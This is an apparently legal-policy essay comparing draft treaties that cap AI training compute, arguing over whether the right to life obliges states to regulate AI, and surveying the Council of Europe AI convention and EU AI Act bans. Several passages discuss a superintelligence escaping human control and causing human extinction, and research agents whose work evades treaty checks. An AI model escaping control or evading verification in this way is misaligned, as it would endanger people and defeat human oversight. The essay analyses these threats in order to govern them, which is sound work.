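The exemptions follow from the same purpose. Article VIII permits and encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The technical body may also approve training above the cap for medical technology or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objects. A program that reads X-rays can't plan human extinction, however much computing power was used to train it. But the permitted research must not advance "general cognitive capabilities", so a model that is good at drug discovery because it is good at reasoning in general is harder to exempt. If the best medical AI turns out to be general AI, the treaty would give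 up some of the benefits of medical AI.

### Earlier drafts

Before MIRI's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed the figure of 10²⁴ as a "Moratorium Threshold", with safety regulation starting at 10²¹. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) is on the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same preamble and compute limits as MIRI's November 2025 draft but differs in other ways.

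| | Miotti, 2023 | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban starts at | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Oversight starts at | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Existing models above the cap | No possession or use | Use continues | Use continues |
| Restricted research | No separate rules | Anything that makes frontier AI more capable or efficient, and approaches other than machine learning | Work that materially advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification |
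| Main decision-makers | All member states, until they create an agency | A new agency with a 15-seat council | The United States and China |

The 2023 proposal is stricter on existing models. GPT-4 was already over the cap, so states would have had to stop people from using it. But the drafting is looser, because Miotti's definition counts only 32-bit operations. Developers mostly train in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so a company could have argued that hardly any of its computing counted. MIRI's definition closes this gap by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses.

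Miotti accounted for improving algorithms by having states review the cap every year. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, states would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ in a little over six years just to hold abilities constant. This helps explain why the later drafts also restrict research, even though Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

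### ControlAI's case and the conditions for lifting a ban

Miotti now runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) proposes that the United States first ban superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement with checks like those in nuclear arms control. It does not propose a compute cap. Miotti cites national security as well as the risk of extinction, arguing that a superintelligence could overpower any government's security forces.

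This argument supports a ban only if the government that builds a superintelligence can't control it. If it could, each state would have a reason to build one first, and a state that obeyed the ban would be taking a large risk. Miotti replies that no technical solution is expected soon, because engineers grow AI systems from data and don't understand the result. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside the models. A government that expected its own scientists to learn how to control a superintelligence in time would probably not be convinced.

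The same question affects how long a ban should last. In October 2025, researchers, politicians and other public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and tens of thousands of people signed the call. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* would keep the ban until the public strongly supports building superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that developers will do so "safely and controllably".

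The scientific condition follows directly from the risk of extinction. It would also put the burden of proof on developers. Customary law does not do this, but states can agree to it by treaty. The public condition needs a different justification, such as a right to consent, because people might reject a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe.

A treaty would also have to specify who decides that a consensus exists. In Miotti's 2023 proposal, a new international agency could lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build such systems safely. The agency would also do the research, so it would be judging its own work.

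MIRI's draft has no such condition in its articles. The treaty has unlimited duration, and only the commentary suggests what might justify ending the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In practice, the United States and China could lift the ban whenever they agreed to, because they are the only initial members of the treaty's Executive Council. The Council's amendments take effect for everyone, and other states may only make recommendations. This is odd for a treaty about the survival of all people, but Scher and colleagues have a practical reason for keeping the Council small, since fewer members can react faster.

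### Does extinction risk justify a limit on size?

Some people defend compute thresholds without wanting a ban. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls them one of the best available ways to identify potentially high-risk models and trigger further scrutiny. A developer whose harmless model exceeds such a threshold loses some time and money on an audit, whereas under MIRI's cap nobody could use the model.

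The risk of extinction is a good reason to accept more errors of this kind, because nobody could correct the opposite error. It therefore justifies a rough measure and a wide safety margin, but not 10²⁴ in particular. A government could agree with the whole preamble and still propose 10²³ or 10²⁵, and MIRI says it isn't attached to its own figure.

The margin also shrinks as methods improve, though estimates of the pace differ. The factor of 3 a year comes from data up to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a factor of 16 to 60 a year since then. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a factor of several a year, possibly ten or more, and notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

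MIRI published its draft in November 2025. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 a year, a 10²⁴ run a year later would match a 3 × 10²⁴ run at the time of publication, which is close to the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. If it falls by a factor of 16, the same run would match one of 1.6 × 10²⁵, so the cap would already permit models well beyond DeepSeek-R1. These figures apply to reproducing abilities that somebody has already reached, which may be easier than reaching new ones. Still, states would have to keep lowering the cap. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it.

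Another problem, raised by Epoch AI, is that most of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Article VIII restricts improvements in "methods for training general-purpose AI systems", which doesn't obviously cover collecting better text. The preamble would help here, because a court that read those words in light of the aim of preventing extinction would have a reason to cover it.

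AI agents that do research are a harder problem. A company could set thousands of copies of an existing model to work on better training methods without starting any large training run. Article VIII would forbid this, as it forbids employees to do the same work, but the agents' work would be hard to detect. The draft's methods for checking research include interviews, employment monitoring and auditors inside companies, which suit human researchers. Its checks on chips aim mainly to distinguish training a model from running one, and a company using these agents would only be running a model.

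Scher and colleagues admit that checking what a running model is doing is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter, and they wanted a treaty before that changed. That judgment predates Miotti's report that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that the leading companies are removing humans from AI development. A treaty on MIRI's terms would let people keep using models trained before it took effect, including ones like Mythos.

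The extinction argument therefore supports both a cap on training and controls on what the most capable existing models may do. Scher and colleagues accept that such controls would be more invasive, and left them out because they hoped to stop AI development before the controls became necessary.

### Surveillance, discrimination and other rights

MIRI's articles do not mention human rights or discrimination, but some of them protect individuals, mostly those the treaty depends on. Whistleblowers get the most protection. States must prevent retaliation against them and their families and offer them asylum, and a secrecy clause in their contracts is void if it conceals violations. The technical body must also protect personal data it sees while inspecting training runs.

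AI researchers get much less protection. American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or who work in related fields, and the treaty's research division could monitor their employment. The version on the book's website would also have allowed monitoring of their "whereabouts", but MIRI's later draft removes this. The agency in the earlier version, however, would have kept information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, while the later draft gives the United States and China everything the technical body receives.

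The draft requires each state to punish prohibited research in proportion to the offence. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Yet the draft gives researchers no right to appeal to an independent body against a penalty or a decision that their research is prohibited. States would still have their existing human rights obligations, so researchers might be able to challenge a penalty in a national court, depending on the country.

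Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse centralised chips and lists of researchers, but argue that the current course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence and kept control of it, perhaps one to ten people might end up in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. Even if they are right, this supports having a treaty but does not explain why this one lacks a right of appeal. They also mention safeguards such as narrow legal powers and transparency, which negotiators could write into the articles without weakening the cap.

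The text of Miotti's 2023 proposal addresses rights slightly better. Its preamble supports "privacy-preserving methods" of monitoring hardware, and its examples of safeguards for models below the cap include rules that protect fundamental rights. But it doesn't specify which rights or how the rules would protect them.

None of the three drafts bans any use of AI because it discriminates or invades privacy. Under MIRI's draft, a government could run a social scoring system for its whole population on an older model in a declared data centre. Inspectors who confirmed that nobody was training a new model there would have no grounds to object.

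## The right to life as a duty to restrict AI development

The treaty drafts that aim to prevent human extinction contain almost nothing about human rights. Druzin and colleagues base their case for regulating AI on the right to life, partly because claims under that right can be brought before a court. A state that wanted to test the general duty of prevention might struggle to find an international tribunal with jurisdiction, but several human rights bodies already hear complaints, including some from climate campaigners.

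The most widely applicable text is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under Article 6, the law must protect everyone's right to life, and nobody may be "arbitrarily deprived" of life. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 independent experts, monitors the Covenant, and its *General comment No. 36* (2019) explains what Article 6 requires. The comment itself isn't binding, but the International Court of Justice has said that it gives the Committee's interpretations "great weight".

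Set out step by step, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The right to life obliges states to protect people, as well as not to kill them. Lawyers call this a positive obligation.
2. The obligation covers threats from private companies, and threats that no human being controls.
3. It covers activities in one state that endanger people in another.
4. It covers threats that are foreseeable but uncertain.
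5. Human extinction caused by AI is such a threat.
6. Therefore states must regulate AI development to reduce the threat.

### Companies and machines out of control

States' positive obligation to protect life is well established. Under General Comment 36, they must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private persons and companies. The Human Rights Committee mentions private hospitals, transport companies and security firms, which governments must supervise continuously, and it would be strange to exempt AI developers.

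The developers themselves have no such obligation. Under the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid harming people's rights, but Druzin and colleagues accept that companies may legally ignore the principles. If a company trained a dangerous model without any oversight, its government, not the company, would be violating human rights law.

A different question is whether governments must also protect people from a model that has escaped human control, since no person or company would be doing the killing. Druzin and colleagues answer by citing *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), which concerned mudslides that hit the town of Tyrnauz in the Caucasus. The authorities had neglected the town's defences and failed to warn residents, and the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the right to life. On this reasoning, a government that must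 protect people from mudslides should also have to protect them from a model that nobody controls.

The duty is easier to establish for AI than for natural hazards, because the court in *Budayeva* gave governments less leeway over dangerous activities that people choose to carry on. For these activities it expects rules on "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision", and Druzin and colleagues call for the same rules for AI. Under General Comment 36, the procedures for administering a new drug must likewise have a basis in law and effective safeguards, because the drug may kill the people who take it.

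### Which states are bound, and whom they must protect

Of the two leading AI powers, the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, but China signed it in 1998 and has not ratified it, so Article 6 does not bind China as treaty law. As a signatory, China must only avoid defeating the Covenant's object and purpose while it decides whether to join, and letting a company train a model is unlikely to do that. Britain, France and Canada are parties. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which both want to host large AI data centres, have not signed.

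The United States also disputes whom the Covenant protects. Under Article 2, each state must ensure the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The US government reads "and" literally, so a person must meet both conditions to be protected, and someone in India does not. *Comments by the Government of the United States of America* (2008) traced this reading to a statement by Eleanor Roosevelt during the drafting in 1950. The UN Human Rights Committee thinks either condition is enough. It also holds that a state must control companies on its territory whose activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people abroad. The United States objected to this extension in its 2017 comments on a draft of General Comment 36.

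European judges have also been reluctant to extend the right to life abroad. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), six young people from Portugal complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of Portugal and 32 other states. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint against Portugal because the applicants had not gone to the Portuguese courts first. It refused to hear the complaint against the other 32 because otherwise a state could owe duties to people almost anywhere in the world. By this reasoning, a German resident could not complain to the Court that France supervises the French AI company Mistral too loosely, though a French resident might be able to.

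The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a broader view in a 2017 advisory opinion. It said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity causing it began in their territory or under their effective control. Druzin and colleagues need this rule, but the opinion was about the environment, and neither the United States nor Canada has joined the American Convention on Human Rights, which the Court interprets.

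The disagreement about whether a state's duties under the Covenant extend beyond its borders matters less for extinction than for almost any other danger. A training run in California that might kill everyone would endanger the roughly 340 million people in the United States, whom their government must protect on any reading of the Covenant. The disagreement would matter a great deal if an American model helped someone start an epidemic that stayed in South Asia. The duty of prevention has the opposite gap, because it covers only harm to other states, so a lawyer would do well to argue both that duty and the right to life.

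For China, Druzin and colleagues rely on customary law. They argue that the right to life binds even states that have not joined the Covenant, because states everywhere recognise it. This is convincing for the core of the right, since no government claims that it may kill people arbitrarily, but much less convincing for a duty to regulate an uncertain technology. Few if any governments have restricted AI because they thought the right to life required it.

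The United States has a further defence against a customary rule. A state that openly objects to a rule while it is forming can usually avoid being bound by it, and American governments have objected on record to duties toward people abroad since at least 1995. This defence would not apply to a duty toward people inside the United States.

The United States, which has the most frontier AI developers, may owe its residents a duty under Article 6 of the Covenant, but they have no obvious way to enforce it. When the country joined, it declared that the Covenant was not "self-executing", which means that American courts do not enforce it without further legislation. In its 2014 review of the United States, the UN Human Rights Committee urged it to fill the resulting gaps and to consider letting individuals complain to the Committee.

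### How likely and how soon the danger must be

Most of the disagreement is about uncertainty. The strictest test comes from *Osman v. The United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1998. A London teacher had become obsessed with a pupil, and in 1988 he shot the boy and killed the boy's father. The family argued that the police should have stopped him. The Court asked whether the police "knew or ought to have known" of a "real and immediate risk" to identified people from somebody's criminal acts, and whether they did what could reasonably be expected of them. It did not want to impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the police. It found no violation, because there was no decisive stage at which the police should have known that the family was in such danger.

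Druzin and colleagues consider this test too narrow for threats to society as a whole, and argue that the law has moved beyond it. The European Court has required states to regulate dangerous activities, such as running a rubbish tip or a reservoir near people's homes, without first asking who in particular might die. Under paragraph 7 of General Comment 36, the duty extends to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state can violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, told a meeting of the Committee in 2016 that states had to deal with the causes of threats, because waiting until the last minute would be too late.

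Two of the authorities cited for this duty mention precaution directly. The 2017 Inter-American opinion requires states to act against possible serious and irreversible environmental damage, even without scientific certainty. Under paragraph 62 of General Comment 36, states should "pay due regard to the precautionary approach". A summary record shows that one member of the UN Human Rights Committee thought "take due note" was too weak during the drafting. But paragraph 62 is about the environment and climate change, and it rests on duties states already have under environmental law. The Committee was combining two existing bodies of law, and there is no comparable body of AI law.

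The cases on dangerous activities are also less helpful than they look. In 1993, methane from the Istanbul rubbish tip exploded and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned of such an explosion. So the judges were ruling on a danger that had already proved real. The duty did exist before the explosion, as Druzin and colleagues say, but nobody had to persuade a court of that in advance. Anyone bringing a case about human extinction would have to, because no court would be left afterwards.

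A closer comparison is *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), which concerned a technology with a small chance of disaster. People living near a nuclear power station objected to the renewal of its licence, and the European Court found that they had not shown a danger that was specific, grave and imminent. The case was about their right to a court hearing, not their right to life, so it is only indirect evidence. Still, someone objecting to a frontier training run would have much the same difficulty showing such a danger.

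#### The climate cases

Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) to show that a threat need not be imminent. A group of Torres Strait Islanders told the UN Human Rights Committee that the sea would make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Committee considered this threat but found no violation of the right to life. Druzin and colleagues do not mention that finding when they discuss the case under that right. The Committee thought that 10 to 15 years left Australia time to protect people or, if necessary, move them, and noted that the government was already building sea walls.

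Opinio Juris' *Why Did the UN Human Rights Committee Refuse Broader Protections* (2022) argues that the majority overlooked the Committee's own General Comment and applied a higher standard from *Teitiota v. New Zealand*, a case with quite different facts. It also objects that the Committee gave Australia credit for unfinished sea walls. Both criticisms seem fair, but a government defending its AI policy would still cite the decision. It could point to a safety institute and a research budget, and argue that they deserve the same credit as Australia's sea walls.

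That defence would weaken as the danger got closer. Australia had years between the warning and the flood and could see the water rising. If a new model became uncontrollable soon after training, its government might not have that much time. The reasoning in *Billy* supports waiting only while later action could still help.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), an association of older Swiss women and four of its members argued before the European Court of Human Rights that heatwaves endangered them. The four women's claims failed because the Court did not accept that they were victims, a status that requires especially intense exposure to the harm and a pressing need for individual protection. The association succeeded because the Court allowed suitable organisations to bring climate cases on behalf of people facing specific threats to their lives, health or well-being.

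This rule about victims is hard to apply to a complaint about extinction. If an AI system might kill everyone, nobody is more exposed than anybody else, so there may be no individual who can complain. An association might be able to complain instead, but the Court justified its rule for associations by the special features of climate change and would have to extend it to AI. The UN committee required less in *Billy*, where the risk to the complainants only had to be "more than a theoretical possibility", though it found this test met partly because they had already suffered from floods and erosion.

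Both groups won on rights other than the right to life. The UN committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to private life, home and culture, and the European Court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. Those rights were easier to use because rising seas and heat were already affecting people. Extinction by AI has no comparable early stage that a court would obviously recognise. A complainant would have to rely on the right to life alone. That claim failed in *Billy*, and the European Court did not decide it in *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

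#### Whether extinction by AI is foreseeable

A government can foresee a danger without thinking it likely. The strongest evidence that governments foresee catastrophic risk from AI is probably their own statements. In 2023 a White House update to the national plan for AI research listed "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence among the long-term risks. That year Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Both governments would find it hard to claim that they had never considered the risk.

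Knowing about a possible risk is still different from knowing about a real one. A ministry may list asteroid impacts among long-term risks without being obliged to build a defence against them. Druzin and colleagues themselves say that most of the experts who warn of extinction claim only that nobody can rule it out, not that it is likely. It would be hard to meet the European Court's test on that basis, but easier to satisfy the UN committee, which has never specified how probable a threat must be to count as "reasonably foreseeable".

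### A training run with a disputed 1% risk

Suppose a British regulator learns that a company is about to start a very large training run. Half the specialists it consults think there is about a 1% chance that the resulting model will kill nearly everyone, and the other half think the chance is negligible. No British law requires a licence for the run. Britain is a party to the European Convention and the Covenant, so both tests apply.

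The regulator clearly knows about the warning, which meets the knowledge requirement in *Osman*. *Osman* also requires a danger to identified people from a crime. In *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), where prisoners on leave had killed a man, the European Court relaxed part of this requirement by accepting that the duty can protect society in general. But the training run would be legal, so *Osman* fits badly even before we consider the probabilities.

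The risk also has to be "real and immediate". Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes the English judge Lord Phillips, who described the risk required in *Osman* as "very high". British judges have since accepted lower risks. In *Rabone v Pennine Care* (2012), the UK Supreme Court found a real and immediate risk where an expert had put a psychiatric patient's risk of suicide at 5% to 20% over a few days. If the regulator gives both groups of specialists equal weight, it will estimate the risk at 0.5%, a tenth of the lowest figure in *Rabone*, and the harm might come months later. A court applying *Osman* would probably find that the regulator could let the run go ahead.

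The company's critics would have a stronger case against Britain for Parliament's failure to pass a licensing law than for the regulator's decision about this one run. The European Court's cases on dangerous activities require states to have a legal framework in place before anything goes wrong, and that requirement does not depend on there being a particular victim.

Under General Comment 36, the threat has to be reasonably foreseeable, but it does not have to be immediate or criminal. A warning from half the specialists would be hard to dismiss. The Committee lists traffic accidents among the dangers that states should address. About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads, or roughly 1 in 42,000 residents. The regulator's estimate of 0.5% is 1 in 200, which would make the training run about 200 times as dangerous to the average resident as a year of traffic.

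The Committee also says that protective measures must not impose "disproportionate burdens" on the state. Britain has 69 million people, so a 0.5% risk means 345,000 expected deaths there. Delaying the run for a few months of outside testing is a small burden by comparison. If the regulator did nothing, Britain would probably be violating Article 6.

General Comment 36 doesn't settle whether the regulator must stop the run if it orders the tests and the specialists still disagree afterwards, and *Billy* suggests that the Committee would count the attempt in Britain's favour. The UN test is therefore better than *Osman* at making a government order tests, but it doesn't require a ban over a 1% risk. If the specialists agreed that the risk was 20%, the choice of legal test would matter much less.

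### From regulation to a ban on development

Human rights courts usually let states choose how to protect life. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court gave governments little freedom over whether to aim for adequate climate protection but a lot of freedom over how to achieve it. Switzerland lost largely because it had not set proper limits on its national emissions. A court that treated AI the same way might require a government to adopt some limit on dangerous development and explain it. The court probably would not choose the limit itself, and a government would be free to choose licensing over a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

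Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work, but they argue that no scientific or military aim could justify an AI programme if it ended in human extinction, because a state may not take life by disproportionate means. If developers can't design AI that respects the right to life, states must ask whether such programmes are compatible with that right at all.

This argument compares the benefits of AI with the worst outcome but leaves out how likely that outcome is. By the same reasoning, air travel would violate the right to life, because cheap holidays do not justify a plane crash. Nobody concludes this, because the chance of a crash and the care that airlines and regulators take also matter. The argument would work if extinction were the probable result of building superintelligence, as MIRI believes, but it would then no longer be an argument about uncertain risks.

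#### Autonomous weapons and weapons of mass destruction

The UN Human Rights Committee comes closest to restricting development itself when it discusses weapons. In paragraph 65 of General Comment 36, the Committee takes the view that states should not develop and put into operation autonomous weapons that lack "human compassion and judgment" "unless it has been established" that their use conforms with Article 6 and other international law. This puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, much as Druzin and colleagues would put it on AI developers.

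A general-purpose model is not a weapon when a company trains it. Paragraph 65 also covers states that acquire or adopt new "means or methods of warfare", so it could apply once an army decided to use such a model to choose targets. But the model would already exist by then, which is too late for anyone who fears that the model itself will be uncontrollable.

Paragraph 66 is stricter: states must refrain from developing, producing or testing weapons of mass destruction, which the Committee describes as indiscriminate and "of a nature to cause destruction of human life on a catastrophic scale". An uncontrollable superintelligence would match that description in its effects, but it would not be a weapon unless somebody meant to use it as one. The Committee also ties these duties to states' existing "international obligations", which include treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons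 but no equivalent treaty on superintelligence.

The history of this paragraph isn't encouraging for people who want a similar one about AI. In 1984 the Committee wrote that states should prohibit the production, testing and possession of nuclear weapons and recognise them as crimes against humanity. When it revised this statement, there was opposition to softening it, while one member welcomed a "minimalist approach", according to another UN Human Rights Committee summary of its debates. Several nuclear-armed states argued that the Covenant didn't cover such weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD*. Nine states still have nuclear weapons. A similar statement about AI would probably change even less, because the danger of AI is disputed, while nobody doubts that nuclear weapons can kill millions of people.

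### Lives that AI might save

A company could invoke the right to life to oppose restrictions on AI. Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, notes that AI can protect this right as well as endanger it, and that scholars had not yet studied the relationship between the two in depth. Druzin and colleagues note that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation encourages states to use AI for health and for protecting life. Under paragraph 26 of General Comment 36, states should act against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. If a frontier model could help cure these diseases, a government that banned it might seem to be neglecting its duty to patients.

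The defence has been used even for autonomous weapons. Shany (2024), in *To Use AI or Not to Use AI*, observes that machines do not get tired or frustrated, and expects them eventually to make better battlefield decisions than soldiers. An army that risks a machine instead of a soldier could also have it wait until it is fired on before shooting. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue against such weapons even if they follow the laws of war better than people do. Their argument does not depend on how many people the weapons kill, so it would do little to justify restricting a model that designs drugs.

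The company's argument has a reasonable legal answer. The duty in paragraph 26 is mainly about giving people access to things that exist, such as food, clean water and health care, and extending it to medicines that nobody has invented would be a large step. The duty to protect people from a foreseeable threat is more direct, and a government can meet it while still supporting narrower medical AI.

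But Druzin and colleagues can't rely too heavily on the medicines being uncertain, since they ask courts to act on an uncertain threat. They would have to argue that extinction is irreversible, whereas a delayed cure can still arrive. This works if the concern is the survival of humanity, but the right to life belongs to individuals, and a patient who dies during a ten-year moratorium does not benefit from a cure developed after it ends.

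## Rights-based bans on particular uses of AI

Governments have hardly ever restricted AI to protect the right to life, but the EU now bans ten AI practices, mostly to protect other rights such as privacy and equality. Each ban covers a use of AI, and none limits how capable a model may be or how much computing power is used to train it.

### Why these rights lead to bans on uses

In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The police found pictures of his protest online and arrested him in the metro a week later, apparently using facial recognition both to identify him and to locate him. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. It warned that this use of the technology could discourage others from protesting.

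The Court condemned the police's use of facial recognition against Glukhin, a peaceful protester who had endangered nobody, but not facial recognition in general. The same software could unlock his phone or help find a kidnapped child.

The right to equality also rules out particular uses of AI. An employer may use a language model to translate a job advertisement, but not to rank the applicants if it marks women down. Other uses threaten fair process, because people can do little to contest being flagged by a computer if they don't know why it flagged them. The Dutch government's SyRI system, for example, combined records from many agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system chose people.

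The prohibition of torture allows no exceptions, but most of these rights are "relative", a term used in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (Kriebitz and Corrigan, 2025). A state may limit a relative right if the limit passes the proportionality test. To apply that test, a judge has to compare a particular intrusion with a particular aim, which isn't possible for a model considered apart from its use. Rights-based bans therefore tend to describe a setting and then list exceptions.

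### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a 46-member organisation, separate from the EU, that set up the European Court of Human Rights. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 1 requires activities throughout the life of an AI system to be fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In an explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) adds that the treaty creates no new human rights and isn't meant to regulate AI technologies as such.

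Article 16(4) comes closest to a ban. Each state must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, each state decides what is incompatible and whether to respond with a ban or something milder. A state should consider a ban only if the risk is unacceptable and it has first looked for ways to reduce that risk, and it should later review whether the ban is still necessary.

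If a government studies live facial recognition at demonstrations, finds it compatible with human rights and allows it, it has probably complied with Article 16(4), even if its reasoning is poor. A protester would do better to rely on Article 4, which requires AI activities to be consistent with the state's existing human rights obligations, or to complain to the national courts and, if they gave no redress, to the European Court, as Glukhin did.

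The convention also leaves out some of the most dangerous uses:

- **National security.** States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although other human rights law still binds them. Ordinary policing stays inside the treaty.
- **Defence.** Matters of national defence are outside it altogether. The negotiators took this wording from the Council's founding statute.
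- **Research and development.** The treaty does not cover work on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The treaty binds a police force that scans faces at a railway station, but not an army that scans faces in a war or a company that is still developing the software in its laboratory.

For private companies, each state may either apply the treaty's main principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles and obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures. CAIDP, a group that campaigns on AI policy, complained that the text did not fully cover private-sector systems, which it thinks have the greatest impact. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, found many of the draft's provisions "very general and abstract",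 which it attributed to the variety of legal systems among the negotiating states.

The convention is not yet in force. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl), listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification doesn't count toward those three. Even if enough states ratified in December 2026, a three-month waiting period would keep the treaty from taking effect until April 2027.

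### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a much more concrete list of bans. Eight have applied since February 2025, and two more took effect on 2 December 2026. The table summarizes each ban and gives a comparable practice that Article 5 does not prohibit, though other laws might.

| Banned practice | Comparable practice outside the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive means, so that significant harm is likely | Ordinary lawful advertising |
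| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty, so that significant harm is likely | Adapting a service to the needs of the same people |
| Social scoring | Checking a borrower's finances |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Helping police assess evidence that links a suspect to a crime |
| Scraping photos indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases | Collecting photos to train an image generator |
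| Inferring emotions at work or in schools | Doing so for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data to deduce their race, politics, religion or sexuality | Labelling a lawfully acquired set of images |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Searching for a kidnapping victim, with authorisation |
| Generating realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent | Generating them with that consent |
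| Generating child sexual abuse material | Narrow cases that national law permits |

The police exception is fairly wide. Besides looking for victims, police may use live facial recognition to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority. But a city must install the cameras and software before its police can use these exceptions, so the ban leaves the means of mass surveillance in place and relies on officials not to misuse them.

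#### The 2026 amendments

The two newest bans came with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that mostly relaxed the EU AI Act. For example, it postponed until August 2028 the rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The European Parliament voted for the package by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act* press release). It became law on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

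Unlike most of the bans on the list, the ban on sexual images also affects general-purpose tools. Orrick reads it as covering more than systems designed to make such images. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection. A company must therefore consider how an ordinary image generator could be misused before selling it there.

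The maximum fine for violating the EU's ban on AI "nudification" is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect.

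#### The separate rules on systemic risk

The same Act treats the most capable models differently. Once a model passes the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU presumes that it poses "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, even if training has not ended.

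These rules also protect rights, since the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to public health and safety. But they apply because of what a model is capable of, even if nobody has used it on anyone. They cover a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP even if its only customers are hospitals, but not a small program that infers employees' emotions, though an employer who uses that program may be violating Article 5.

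The EU has both kinds of rule in one law, but it prohibits only uses outright. A developer that complies with the systemic-risk rules may sell its model, whereas social scoring is illegal however thoroughly the system has been tested. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but the maximum fine for breaking the systemic-risk rules, €15 million or 3% of turnover, is lower than the fine for a prohibited use. A company with a turnover of €100 billion would risk a fine of €3 billion for neglecting its safety tests and €7 billion for scoring citizens.

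### Precaution before deployment

The UN human rights office has gone further than either text in one respect. Its June 2026 report applies the precautionary principle to AI, according to a summary in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026). It says states should not deploy AI in high-risk settings, or should prohibit it, where they can't effectively reduce the risks. The report's examples are policing, border control, welfare and the military, so it covers uses that the Council of Europe convention leaves out.

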